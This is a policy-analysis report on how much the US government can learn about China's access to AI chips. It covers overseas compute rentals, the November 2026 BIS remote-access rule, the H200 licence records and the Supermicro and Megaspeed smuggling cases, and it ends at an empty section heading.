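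These unknowns could change an estimate of the rented compute tenfold. Suppose Chinese companies leased 650 megawatts. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, that could power 520,000 H200s, or 520,000 H100e, which is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China by the end of 2025. If only a tenth of the power went to AI servers, the total would be 52,000 H100e, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate.

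Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, gives a different account in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. He says that the largest cloud companies in Malaysia are "generally western-dominated" and mostly use their capacity themselves. Both accounts could be accurate, since he was describing the whole country and S&P Global was describing one state. Western companies may also own more of their sites, which a survey of leases could miss. But the minister was reassuring investors about the new American rule, which gave him a reason to play down the Chinese share.

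Press reports of individual deals give chip numbers. The 300 servers in the suitcase story would hold 2,400 chips if each had the usual eight. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, was getting access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, or more than 5,000 H100e. In March 2026 the Journal reported a much larger plan for ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, to use about 36,000 B200s, or around 80,000 H100e, in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

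If ByteDance's plan went ahead in full, these deals add up to almost 90,000 H100e, more than an eighth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. This is a rough minimum for how much computing power Chinese firms rent abroad. An analyst could try to estimate the full amount by dividing this figure by a detection rate, as Epoch AI did for smuggling, but there is even less evidence to base the rate on. Renting was generally thought lawful, so there have been few prosecutions to reveal contracts.

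### Who could see a rental?

In the Jakarta deal, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American server maker. Aivres sold the servers to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company whose customer was INF Tech. Each company had records of the one it dealt with, but no one had to report the whole chain to officials. Sending the chips to Indonesia did not require a licence, so BIS had no licence application naming the user.

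A colocation operator, which rents data-centre space to tenants that run their own servers, may know less than a cloud company about who uses the computing power. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told a Malaysian newspaper that colocation operators "may have limited visibility over the ultimate users of the computing capacity". The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) also reports his view that most operators have promised their clients confidentiality. An operator can estimate from its electricity meters how much equipment a tenant is running, but it would have to ask the tenant to find out whose programs are on the servers.

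In late November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that his ministry also did not yet have details from operators about their customers in China. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) dates Malaysia's requirements for American AI chips to July 2025. These requirements apply to chips that leave or pass through the country, so they do not cover chips that stay in Malaysia and are rented to Chinese firms.

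American officials could ask an exporter for its records to identify the first buyer and perhaps the data centre. To learn more, they depended on a foreign company's cooperation, unless the cloud provider was American and therefore subject to US surveillance law. The government could have learned about a particular contract it already suspected, but it had no routine way to add up all of them.

### The rule that nobody enforced

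The Biden administration tried to close this gap in its last week. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, would have required a licence to send advanced chips to most countries, including Malaysia. Owners of large data centres could have applied to be vetted by BIS instead of applying for a licence for each shipment. Once approved, they could have bought chips in large quantities (Mayer Brown, 2025), but would have had to report regularly to BIS.

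The rule had gaps. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025) found a "big loophole" in the rule's restrictions on Chinese use of the cloud, though SemiAnalysis thought the rule could still disrupt big projects in places such as Johor. Small orders would also not have needed a licence. The allowance for them was more than twice the threshold in the 2026 rule, according to WilmerHale, so a data centre could have received at least 1,500 H100s without one.

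Companies were due to start complying with the Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS told its enforcement staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, 2025). The replacement took eighteen months, and the press reports on INF Tech and ByteDance both date from this period. Had the rule been in force, BIS would have had paperwork on the data centres involved.

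The ban on selling chips to Chinese companies gave them a reason to rent computing power abroad, but BIS lacked records of the rentals because the government had dropped a control that would have produced some. This complicates the argument that controls reduce what the United States knows about China's AI compute.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a "significant volume" of compute to companies with headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. China is on that list, with 23 others. A subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places.

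The threshold is an aggregate TPP of more than 12 million, which BIS calculates by adding up the TPP of the chips. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s, or 94 standard eight-chip servers. About 330 B200s reach the same total, and they fit in fewer than five 72-chip racks. The Malaysian rental in the suitcase story would have been roughly three times the threshold, and ByteDance's plan more than a hundred times.

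An operator can't stay under the limit just by splitting one customer's computing power across several buildings. BIS adds together the compute in "linked data centers", which it defines as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't make clear whether an operator must also add together the compute of separate Chinese customers. Suppose two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 500 H100s at one site. Each has access to 8 million TPP, which is below the threshold, but together they have 16 million. If BIS counts them separately, one data centre could serve ten such customers without a licence.

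The chip seller must get information from the data centre about its know-your-customer checks, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The seller may also have to ask about the customer's own clients, because BIS restricts compute for non-Chinese companies that train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them.

BIS also presumes that a seller knows of a prohibited use if the data centre cannot or will not say who will use the chips, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Previously, a seller who asked no questions could more easily claim not to know. Now the seller may lose the sale without that information, so data centres that want more chips have a reason to collect it.

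The rule also covers chips already abroad. If a data centre starts giving a Chinese company compute above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs permission, even if the operator wasn't involved in the original export. Data centres that were already doing so must obtain a licence within 90 days. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer put the deadline at 17 February 2027 and note that applying by then is not enough. BIS warns that operators who miss the deadline will "face future export restrictions."

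BIS exempts compute that a Chinese company uses only for a commercial recommender system that doesn't generate new content, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app. Katten found that the text contradicts itself. The preamble gives existing data centres that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, but the rule itself exempts them if the supplier files a report. The exception could be large, since companies such as ByteDance run very large recommender systems. The same chips can train language models, and a provider that doesn't monitor its customers would not notice if one started doing so.

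A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Advanced chips going to these countries now need a licence, whoever will use them. (Holland & Knight also list a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.) If the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States, the exporter can send a monthly report instead of getting a licence. But American ownership doesn't exempt a data centre from the limit on Chinese customers.

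### What BIS will and won't learn

In the monthly reports, the exporter must name the parties, their ultimate parents, the final destination and any further end users, and must give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date (National Law Review, 2026). Together with the licence applications from other buyers, these reports should give BIS a nearly complete count of the new chips that lawfully enter the five countries, which is more exact than anything customs codes have provided.

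The information about Chinese customers is patchier, as the table shows.

| Arrangement | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies use more than 12 million TPP | Licence application | BIS |
| Chinese companies use less than that | The data centre's checks on customers and owners | Data centre and chip seller; BIS on request |
| Recommender systems only | Report on the customer, the TPP provided and the checks made | BIS |
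| New chips for American-owned sites in the five countries | Monthly report | BIS |
| New chips for other owners in the five countries | Licence application | BIS |
| Chips that American export rules don't cover | None required | |

A data centre that bought its chips before November 2026 and keeps its Chinese customers below the threshold may not have to send BIS anything. Records of the checks on small customers also stay in private files until BIS asks for them. The rule therefore helps an official investigating one company more than an analyst estimating how much compute Chinese firms rent worldwide. Even so, before the rule took effect, chip sellers did not have to ask data centres who owned their customers.

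The checks depend on customers giving accurate answers. An offshore parent like the one in the suitcase story could hide Chinese control from a data centre that relies on company registers. But the data centre now has a reason to ask who owns the parent, and if the customer lies, investigators will at least have a signed statement to compare with what they find.

How much BIS learns also depends on how many licences it grants. It has promised to consider rental applications case by case, whereas it presumes it will refuse most direct sales to China. If it approves many large rentals, Chinese companies can keep using those data centres and BIS will know about them. If it refuses nearly all of them, the applications will describe plans the companies have dropped, and there may be no record of the compute they use instead. BIS wrote the rule to stop circumvention, so it seems likely to refuse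 applications involving the biggest AI developers.

A court could also limit the rule. BIS used to support the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access to chips. WilmerHale points out that Congress never passed the bill and that BIS may lack the authority for parts of what it has now done. If a judge agreed, some of the new record-keeping would stop.

### Where could the demand go?

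Chinese companies could sign smaller contracts to stay below the threshold, which limits how much compute a customer can use at once but not how long the customer can use it. A cluster of 750 H100s is too small for the largest models, but it can do substantial work over several months. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, which have the same processing speed as H100s. The 750 H100s would provide that in about five months (2,800,000 ÷ 750 ≈ 3,700 hours). DeepSeek used 2,048 chips and finished in under two months, and its figure leaves out earlier experiments.

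A large developer could try to rent just under the limit from dozens of unconnected operators. Training one model across so many sites would be slow, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Inference, which means running a finished model for users, is much easier to split because each site can answer different requests. The rule may therefore restrict training more than inference, and BIS could lose track of inference spread across many small contracts.

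Some operators may make Chinese use easier to count. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. An operator that does this will have a clear figure for its Chinese business, though it may also be doing it to keep BIS from adding the sites together.

A data centre abroad could also install Huawei's chips, which would add to the compute available to Chinese developers without appearing in Nvidia's accounts. Huawei could not meet demand even in China in 2026, so its sales abroad are unlikely to replace much of the lost business soon.

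The more serious risk is that demand moves into China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* says that some of the chips sent to South-East Asia were probably smuggled onward, but asks why anyone would do that when renting seemed to be lawful. By the same logic, a company that can no longer rent has more reason to pay a smuggler, though it might instead buy licensed H200s or Chinese chips. The choice matters to Washington because a licensed H200 comes with paperwork, but once a rack is smuggled from Johor to Shanghai, BIS can no longer make its owner answer questions.

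By early December 2026 the rule was weeks old, and operators with existing Chinese customers still had until February to get licences. No evidence yet showed which way most of the demand would go.

### Malaysia's plan and the first reactions

Malaysia is preparing its own disclosure rules. On 12 November, before BIS announced its rule, Johari said that data centres would have to disclose how much electricity they use and how many AI chips they import. He later said that the disclosure would apply only to chips under American export controls, which would leave out Huawei's. The Malaysian government expects to put a data-centre bill before parliament in 2027.

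With both figures, Malaysian officials could check one against the other. A site that imported 10,000 H200s should draw about 12.5 megawatts when the chips are busy. If its meter never goes above 5 megawatts, many of the chips are idle, broken or somewhere else. The check would work best at sites used only for AI, because ordinary servers or undeclared Huawei chips could use enough power to hide that chips were missing. It would show only that the chips were still there. To learn who was using them, officials would need the customer information that the ministry has begun to collect. The government has not said whether it would share any of this information with Washington.

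Washington has given Malaysia reasons to cooperate. BIS writes that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions or tighter chip licensing. Amir said that Malaysia "will comply", and the government has promised to tell data centres not to serve companies that the United States has blacklisted. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government was also asking Washington to explain the rule, and would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once it had an official answer. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's economic growth in 2027 if it disrupted data centres for six months and delayed a quarter of current construction.

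Nvidia said it would apply the rule worldwide and work with the industry on compliance. Royce Tan wanted a secure and confidential way for operators to report, so that the authorities could identify the affected sites without exposing commercial secrets. Industry lawyers have mostly complained about the work involved, since operators may have to rewrite contracts that give them no right to ask about their customers' customers. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for "closing dangerous export control loopholes" but did not mention what the government might learn from it.

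Beijing may have less power to block these disclosures than those for H200 sales. Triolo doubted that Beijing would let Chinese buyers of H200s reveal their customers. The operator of a Malaysian data centre is subject to Malaysian law and needs American chips, so it has a strong reason to tell the seller what it knows. Beijing could still tell Chinese companies not to disclose who owns them or what they are training. Under the new presumption, an operator that could not get that information would have trouble buying more chips, and it might drop the customer.

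## What do export licences tell the US government?

A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China must first apply to BIS, and the application gives the government information it would not get from an ordinary sale. The applicant names the purchaser, any company that will handle the goods on the way, the company that will receive them (the ultimate consignee) and the end user. It also states the product, quantity, price and intended use. BIS normally passes the application to the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which can compare the names with what they already know and have 30 days to recommend a decision.

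After approval, the exporter cites the licence number in its customs declaration for each shipment. The government can then count how many chips it has allowed to be exported and how many have left the country.

### A notice instead of a licence

In October 2023, BIS introduced a procedure lighter than licensing. A seller could send China certain chips just below the main performance line without a licence if it notified BIS 25 days in advance, and the government used that time to decide whether the sale needed one. The procedure also covered some powerful gaming cards. The Commerce Department said the notices for those cards would increase visibility into shipments and help prevent misuse, so gathering information was a declared purpose of this control.

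But the procedure did not cover the most important chip, Nvidia's H20. A data-centre chip generally needed a notice if its TPP was 2,400 or more, or somewhat less if its die was small relative to its performance. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a large die, so Nvidia could sell it to China without filing a notice. China reportedly imported roughly one million below-threshold Nvidia chips in 2024, and most were probably H20s. BIS received no filings for H20 sales to China until it began to require licences in April 2025.

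### What the H200 rule added

The January 2026 rule asks for much more than an ordinary application. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, such as the H200 and AMD's MI325X. To get case-by-case review instead of a presumption of refusal, BIS requires the applicant to:

- state how many units of the chip it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and keep sales to China at or below half of that amount, measured by TPP;
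- certify that the sale will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need;
- certify that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no barred organisation will use them remotely;
- describe how the Chinese recipient checks its customers and physically protects the chips;
- list the recipient's cloud customers from China and seven other countries;
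- confirm that a cloud provider or its customers will not pass models trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission;
- have an independent American laboratory confirm the chips' specifications before they leave the country.

The laboratory may test a sample from each batch instead of every chip. It checks processing speed, memory and connections to other chips, so BIS can confirm that chips sold as H200s are H200s, though nobody had much doubt about that when Nvidia was the seller. BIS says that the conditions will bring "additional transparency on the commodities being exported". That is accurate, but an American laboratory cannot verify who uses the chips.

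Because of the volume limit, licence applicants had to give BIS the exact American sales figure, which outsiders have to estimate. In *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China*, a CFR commentary, McGuire cites analysts who thought Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, which would allow one million for China. CNAS (2026) estimated the limit at almost 900,000.

The paperwork is lighter than the list of conditions suggests. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of form-filling in total, or 17 minutes per application. Such official estimates tend to be low, but 17 minutes leaves little time to research who owns the buyer.

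### The records released in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published BIS's tables of applications to sell these chips to China. The tables cover December 2025 to 11 May 2026. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million chips and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868, in 21 applications.

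The table below combines the entries in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). Some of the figures in the last two rows are calculated.

| Buyer, including subsidiaries | Nvidia chips | AMD chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
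| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | 24,780 | 75,000 | 99,780 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | | 43,000 |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | | 4,000 |
| Other buyers | about 283,000 | | about 283,000 |
| All buyers | about 580,000 | about 300,000 | 879,868 |

The split between Nvidia and AMD matches a separate count. Attack of the Fanboy's *The Commerce Department approved sales of AI chips to Chinese military firms* cites a Washington Post figure of nearly 580,000 for Nvidia, which equals the total minus AMD's four approvals of 75,000.

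Seven of the approvals are for exactly 75,000 chips, so BIS was probably applying a ceiling for each buyer and maker. Alibaba asked for about 950,000 chips and got 75,000, while Tencent, Baidu and BYD got everything they requested, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Sales records show only what a company bought, so refused requests add evidence of what it wanted. That evidence is rough, because a buyer that expects rationing has a reason to ask for too much, and the requests add up to more than three times McGuire's estimate of the limit for H200s.

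Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received approval for 272,000 chips, nearly a third of the total. All four are now on a Pentagon list of companies that it considers part of China's military sector. This list is separate from Commerce's Entity List and does not by itself prohibit chip sales. The Pentagon listed Tencent in January 2025, before the applications. It added the other three in February 2026, withdrew the February list, and added them again in June, after the period the tables cover. An official reviewing Alibaba's application that spring would have known about the company's recent listing and its withdrawal.

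### What an open sale would have left on file

The value of these records depends on what the government would have known without them. The table compares a licensed H200 with an Nvidia chip that needs no licence and goes from Taiwan to a server maker and then to a Chinese internet company.

| | Open sale | Licensed H200 sale |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity and type | In Nvidia's books, which BIS can ask to see | In the application, the laboratory's certificate and an American customs declaration |
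| Location | The first delivery address, often a server factory | The recipient's address in China, as declared |
| Owner | The direct customer, perhaps a distributor | The purchaser and the final recipient, as declared |
| Use | Usually nothing | The declared use and the recipient's listed cloud customers |

When a sale is licensed, BIS has the buyer's name before the first chip ships and doesn't have to ask Nvidia for its records, a request that can come late. Commerce and the Justice Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to the company, according to RedState's *House Drops Nvidia AI Chip License Records* (2026).

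One application in the released records shows why this could be useful. On 6 April 2026 Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 H200s to New Century Lettall Data Service. Dhar reported in the New York Times article *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that Lettall's ownership traces in part to an investment firm controlled by the sister of Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. According to RedState, the group also owns most of a company that makes parts for Chinese radar and missiles. Nvidia says it never shipped an H200 to Lettall and will not do so. Without a licence requirement, officials might have learned of such a sale only after somebody complained.

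### Approved, not shipped

The released tables mark the approved transactions "Approved, not shipped", so they show what was permitted, not how many chips are in China. An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, and an MI325X is about 1.3 times as fast, so delivery of all the approved chips would have given China about 970,000 H100e. That is nearly 50% more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled by the end of 2025.

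Deliveries were far smaller than approvals. In July 2026 Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters. Beijing had approved few purchases. Nvidia's H200 revenue from China in the quarter to October corresponded to only around 100,000 chips, and the company then stopped shipping. Treating Nvidia's approvals as deliveries would have overestimated its H200 sales almost sixfold.

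The Reuters figure of about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong does not fit Nvidia's revenue, but it is close to the 580,000 that BIS had licensed Nvidia to sell. Perhaps a source was talking about licences and a listener thought they meant shipments. This is speculation, and the similarity could be a coincidence, particularly since BIS approved more buyers after May.

Officials can calculate total shipments by adding up the exporters' customs declarations. The public has only Kessler's description of the amount as "minimal", Nvidia's dollar total and a table that ends in May.

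### "Low" risk every time

Nvidia and AMD stated in every application in the release, including the one for Lettall, that the risk of diversion was low. Because the answer was always the same, it could not help officials tell safe buyers from risky ones. The companies also have an interest in giving that answer, because they need approval to make the sale.

The hardest test of such statements so far concerns the companies Nvidia named as possible installers, which assemble chips into servers for the final buyer. Representative Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, called two of them, New Matrix and Maginfra, "fake companies". The committee's statement refers more cautiously to "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

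Most of the evidence comes from New York Times reporters, whose findings appear in The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). New Matrix was 17 months old in November 2026. When Commerce approved it, its registered address was a compound that thousands of companies use as their address on paper. It later moved to an address in a Beijing industrial park, where reporters found an empty space with wires hanging from the ceiling. The property managers had no record of the company. Two of its main owners appear in the records of companies connected to Wise Road, a private equity firm, and its founder. Commerce put Wise Road on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts who examined the records thought New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road.

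Maginfra's address was a small locked room with a few chairs and empty desks. The company shares staff and patents with Inspur, a large server maker on the Entity List, and analysts believe it is an Inspur offshoot. Maginfra did not respond to the reporters. A third installer, Aivres, also has ties to Inspur. Aivres is the American company that supplied servers for the Jakarta rental deal.

BIS replied that it checks all applications carefully, and Nvidia replied that its sales support American jobs, according to *NYT*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of the reporting. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo told Dhar that all the company's shipments were legal and authorised. Neither Nvidia nor BIS has publicly said who owns New Matrix.

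This is good evidence that the two companies conceal who is behind them, but it does not show that they smuggle chips. If Maginfra is Inspur under another name, it may still assemble servers, and the chips may still go to the customer on the licence. A company that American law bars from receiving controlled chips would then have received them, but this would not make the count of Alibaba's or Tencent's chips wrong. If New Matrix exists to pass chips to someone else, the licence file is wrong about the owner, the location and the use. Officials reading the file could not tell these cases apart.

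BIS could have looked further. In May 2025 it gave exporters a list of warning signs of diversion, which according to RedState includes large orders from new customers, companies with little online presence, and empty offices. Reporters found several of these signs by checking corporate registries and making a visit. BIS failed to check the companies' names properly, but it had those names only because of the licence requirement.

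### Who may read the file

Licence records almost never become public. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars Commerce from publishing licence applications, even in response to a freedom-of-information request, unless the Secretary finds that release is in the national interest. Companies have a reasonable case for this protection, since an application would show rivals who a company's customers are, what those customers pay and what they plan to build.

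Congress has more access than the public. Under the Act, Commerce must give licence information to a responsible committee if its chairman or senior minority member asks. A letter in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Oversight Request Renewal* (2023) requested all licence applications under several rules every three months, referring to "visibility into the end-use and end-users of controlled technology". The committee may publish confidential information only if it decides that withholding the information is contrary to the national interest. Mast used this power to publish in November, and the committee calls the result the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history. A Commerce spokesman called it evidence of the department's openness with Congress.

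Under the law, analysts wait a long time for information about licences and then get only part of it. BIS knew about each approval the day it was granted. In May, the public knew from Reuters that about ten Chinese companies had clearance, but not how many chips they could buy. The total appeared six months later, at the height of a scandal over Nvidia. It was already out of date, because Reuters had reported in July that BIS had since approved a unit of the telecoms company ZTE and two other Chinese firms.

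The secrecy also withholds information from outsiders who might notice mistakes. The New York Times learned about New Matrix and Maginfra from people familiar with the approvals and from documents its reporters saw, before the committee published anything. Without those sources, nobody outside the government would have had a reason to visit either office.

### Can BIS check what happens in China?

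*A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a Californian think tank, accepts that the H200 rule's safeguards appear to offer a way to screen out military users. But it calls verifying the intended use inside China "structurally very difficult". A buyer can redirect chips after import, a shell company can hide who benefits, and Chinese policy deliberately mixes civilian and military research, so a cloud company may serve civilian and military customers from the same building. The memo concludes that how well the controls work will depend less on how strict the conditions are than on whether anyone can credibly audit them.

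Nvidia has to certify that no military user will get remote access to the chips it sells to Chinese companies. McGuire, a former US official, argues that the Commerce Department has few means of proving that Nvidia knew such a certificate was false. He notes that the most likely buyers are companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have documented relationships with China's military and security services.

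Under the rule, Nvidia asks the Chinese recipient who its cloud customers are and how it checks them, then sends the answers to BIS. If the recipient lies, Nvidia unknowingly submits a false certificate, and the person who lied is in China, which makes the rule harder to enforce. CNAS came to much the same conclusion and called the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable".

In October 2026, a Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s although it is on the Entity List, according to Reuters reporting repeated in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). Smugglers also bring H200s into China, so the purchase does not prove that the chips were diverted from a licensed shipment. Licence files could not rule that out either, because they end with the declared recipient.

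Commerce and the industry have mostly answered critics by pointing to the conditions on sales. Kessler said in January that sales "under controlled conditions" would strengthen American technology (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). Commerce later said that the rule added significant national security requirements (Outlook India, 2026). Nvidia emphasised that the review took more than half a year and that BIS approved limited volumes under strict terms. AMD said it had a rigorous compliance process. These replies describe controls applied before export and don't address the critics' question about what happens to the chips afterwards.

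BIS says in the rule that it will "routinely confirm the accuracy" of relevant parts of the certificates by any method it thinks appropriate. It can also refuse the next application without proving a lie in court, so McGuire's point about proof does not apply to that power. A company that wants chips every year could lose future supplies if officials come to distrust it. This threat is weaker when Beijing is already discouraging the purchases, and it works only if officials find a reason for distrust.

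BIS is short of staff for this work. According to Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth*, it has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff, and the resulting delays are to blame for the slow start of H200 sales. Legis1 reports that at the July hearing Kessler called his enforcement unit overburdened and defended a request for another $215 million. Tang and Tran ask whether the intelligence agencies are now better placed than BIS to make enforcement credible.

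How much BIS can ask for also depends on the buyers. In early 2026 Kessler gave Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, the proposed conditions for H200 sales. Nvidia then sought comments from Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and Teter presented their position to US agencies on a call, according to the House committee's summary of his testimony in December. It is unclear whether Commerce changed anything as a result. The arrangement looks bad because the companies BIS wanted to know more about were commenting on what they would have to disclose. But BIS had a practical reason to find out what they would accept. Tang and Tran warn that stricter customer checks increase Beijing's fear of espionage and give Chinese companies a reason to rely on domestic chips.

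## What do investigations, inspections and tracking reveal?

A licence file names the company that is supposed to receive the chips, and smuggled servers have no licence file. To find out where hardware actually went, officials have to investigate suspects, visit warehouses or track shipments. This work has produced the most detailed public evidence about smuggling, but only for a few cases and usually long after the chips moved.

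### The Supermicro case

The largest American prosecution concerns servers from Supermicro, a Californian company that accounts for about 9 percent of Nvidia's revenue. On 19 March 2026 prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Wally Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Steven Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that the men had a South-East Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, order servers in its own name. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

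Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. In a passage that Epoch AI quotes, they also allege that "most" of Company-1's orders went to China, but they give no figure. Prosecutors can confirm total sales from the manufacturer's books, but they need other evidence to prove how much reached China. If prices were the same throughout, $510 million would buy about 16,000 of the roughly 80,000 chips that Epoch AI attributes to the whole scheme.

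Investigators also learned things that sales records don't contain. About a fifth of the shipments by value took place in those few weeks of 2025, and they may have been rushed to avoid a new licence requirement. Business Standard's *US charges Super Micro co-founder with smuggling AI chips to China* quotes a January 2025 message in which Liaw allegedly told a Company-1 executive to "speed these up before May 13", when the AI Diffusion Rule was about to require licences for South-East Asia. The defendants' encrypted messages also discussed where in China to send the servers, so prosecutors may know of destinations that they have not made public.

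Supermicro's staff were suspicious long before the public heard anything. As Company-1's orders grew, the compliance team held shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang got the holds lifted. Supermicro, which is not a defendant, says the men deceived it.

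Liaw and Sun pleaded not guilty in the spring, and the judge set a trial for 2 November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай*. Sun later changed his plea to guilty, which became public when the court unsealed documents in October, according to MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion*. Liaw still denied the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's guilt or the full $2.5 billion.

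### Megaspeed

The Megaspeed case began with a comparison of the company's imports with the hardware found at its sites. Bloomberg reported in late 2025 that Megaspeed had imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips since 2023. When Nvidia inspected the sites, it catalogued servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The difference is the 50,000 missing chips on Epoch AI's list, or 37 percent of the imports.

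A gap like this shows that chips were not where the inspectors counted, but it doesn't show that they were in China. Some could have been in warehouses or in transit, or Megaspeed could have sold them lawfully to someone else. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them. To settle the matter, an independent auditor would need to compare the serial numbers in the import records with those on the machines on site.

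Megaspeed says it operates lawfully and complies with American export controls, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. This general denial doesn't account for the 50,000 chips.

The US government began looking at Megaspeed in 2024, when Commerce officials monitoring for diversion noticed suspicious activity. In 2025 American and Singaporean officials jointly inspected its premises and questioned Alice Huang, then one of its executives. The Korea Times reports that Singapore did not find enough evidence to charge her. Singaporean authorities are still investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations about server purchases and whether servers shipped to Malaysia were sent on elsewhere. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that the chips never entered Singapore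 and that his country does not enforce American export controls. Singapore therefore has to prove an offence under its own law, which may not require establishing where the chips ended up.

Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that the company stopped supplying Megaspeed after it was refused permission to open certain boxes at a Malaysian site. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on its internal no-sale list in June 2025, a month after Commerce asked for its sales records. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed but was still investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

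On 17 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments publicly confirmed a criminal investigation, and on 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion. The listing is an administrative judgement about risk, so BIS did not have to prove in court that any chip had reached China. Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026) reports that BIS will refuse licences for the listed companies by default.

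BIS could have acted earlier, and its delay kept information from other sellers. Nvidia knew by mid-2025 that officials were asking about Megaspeed, but a server maker checking the Entity List would not have found Megaspeed there for another 17 months. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Democratic lawmakers have opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation.

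### How late and how selective?

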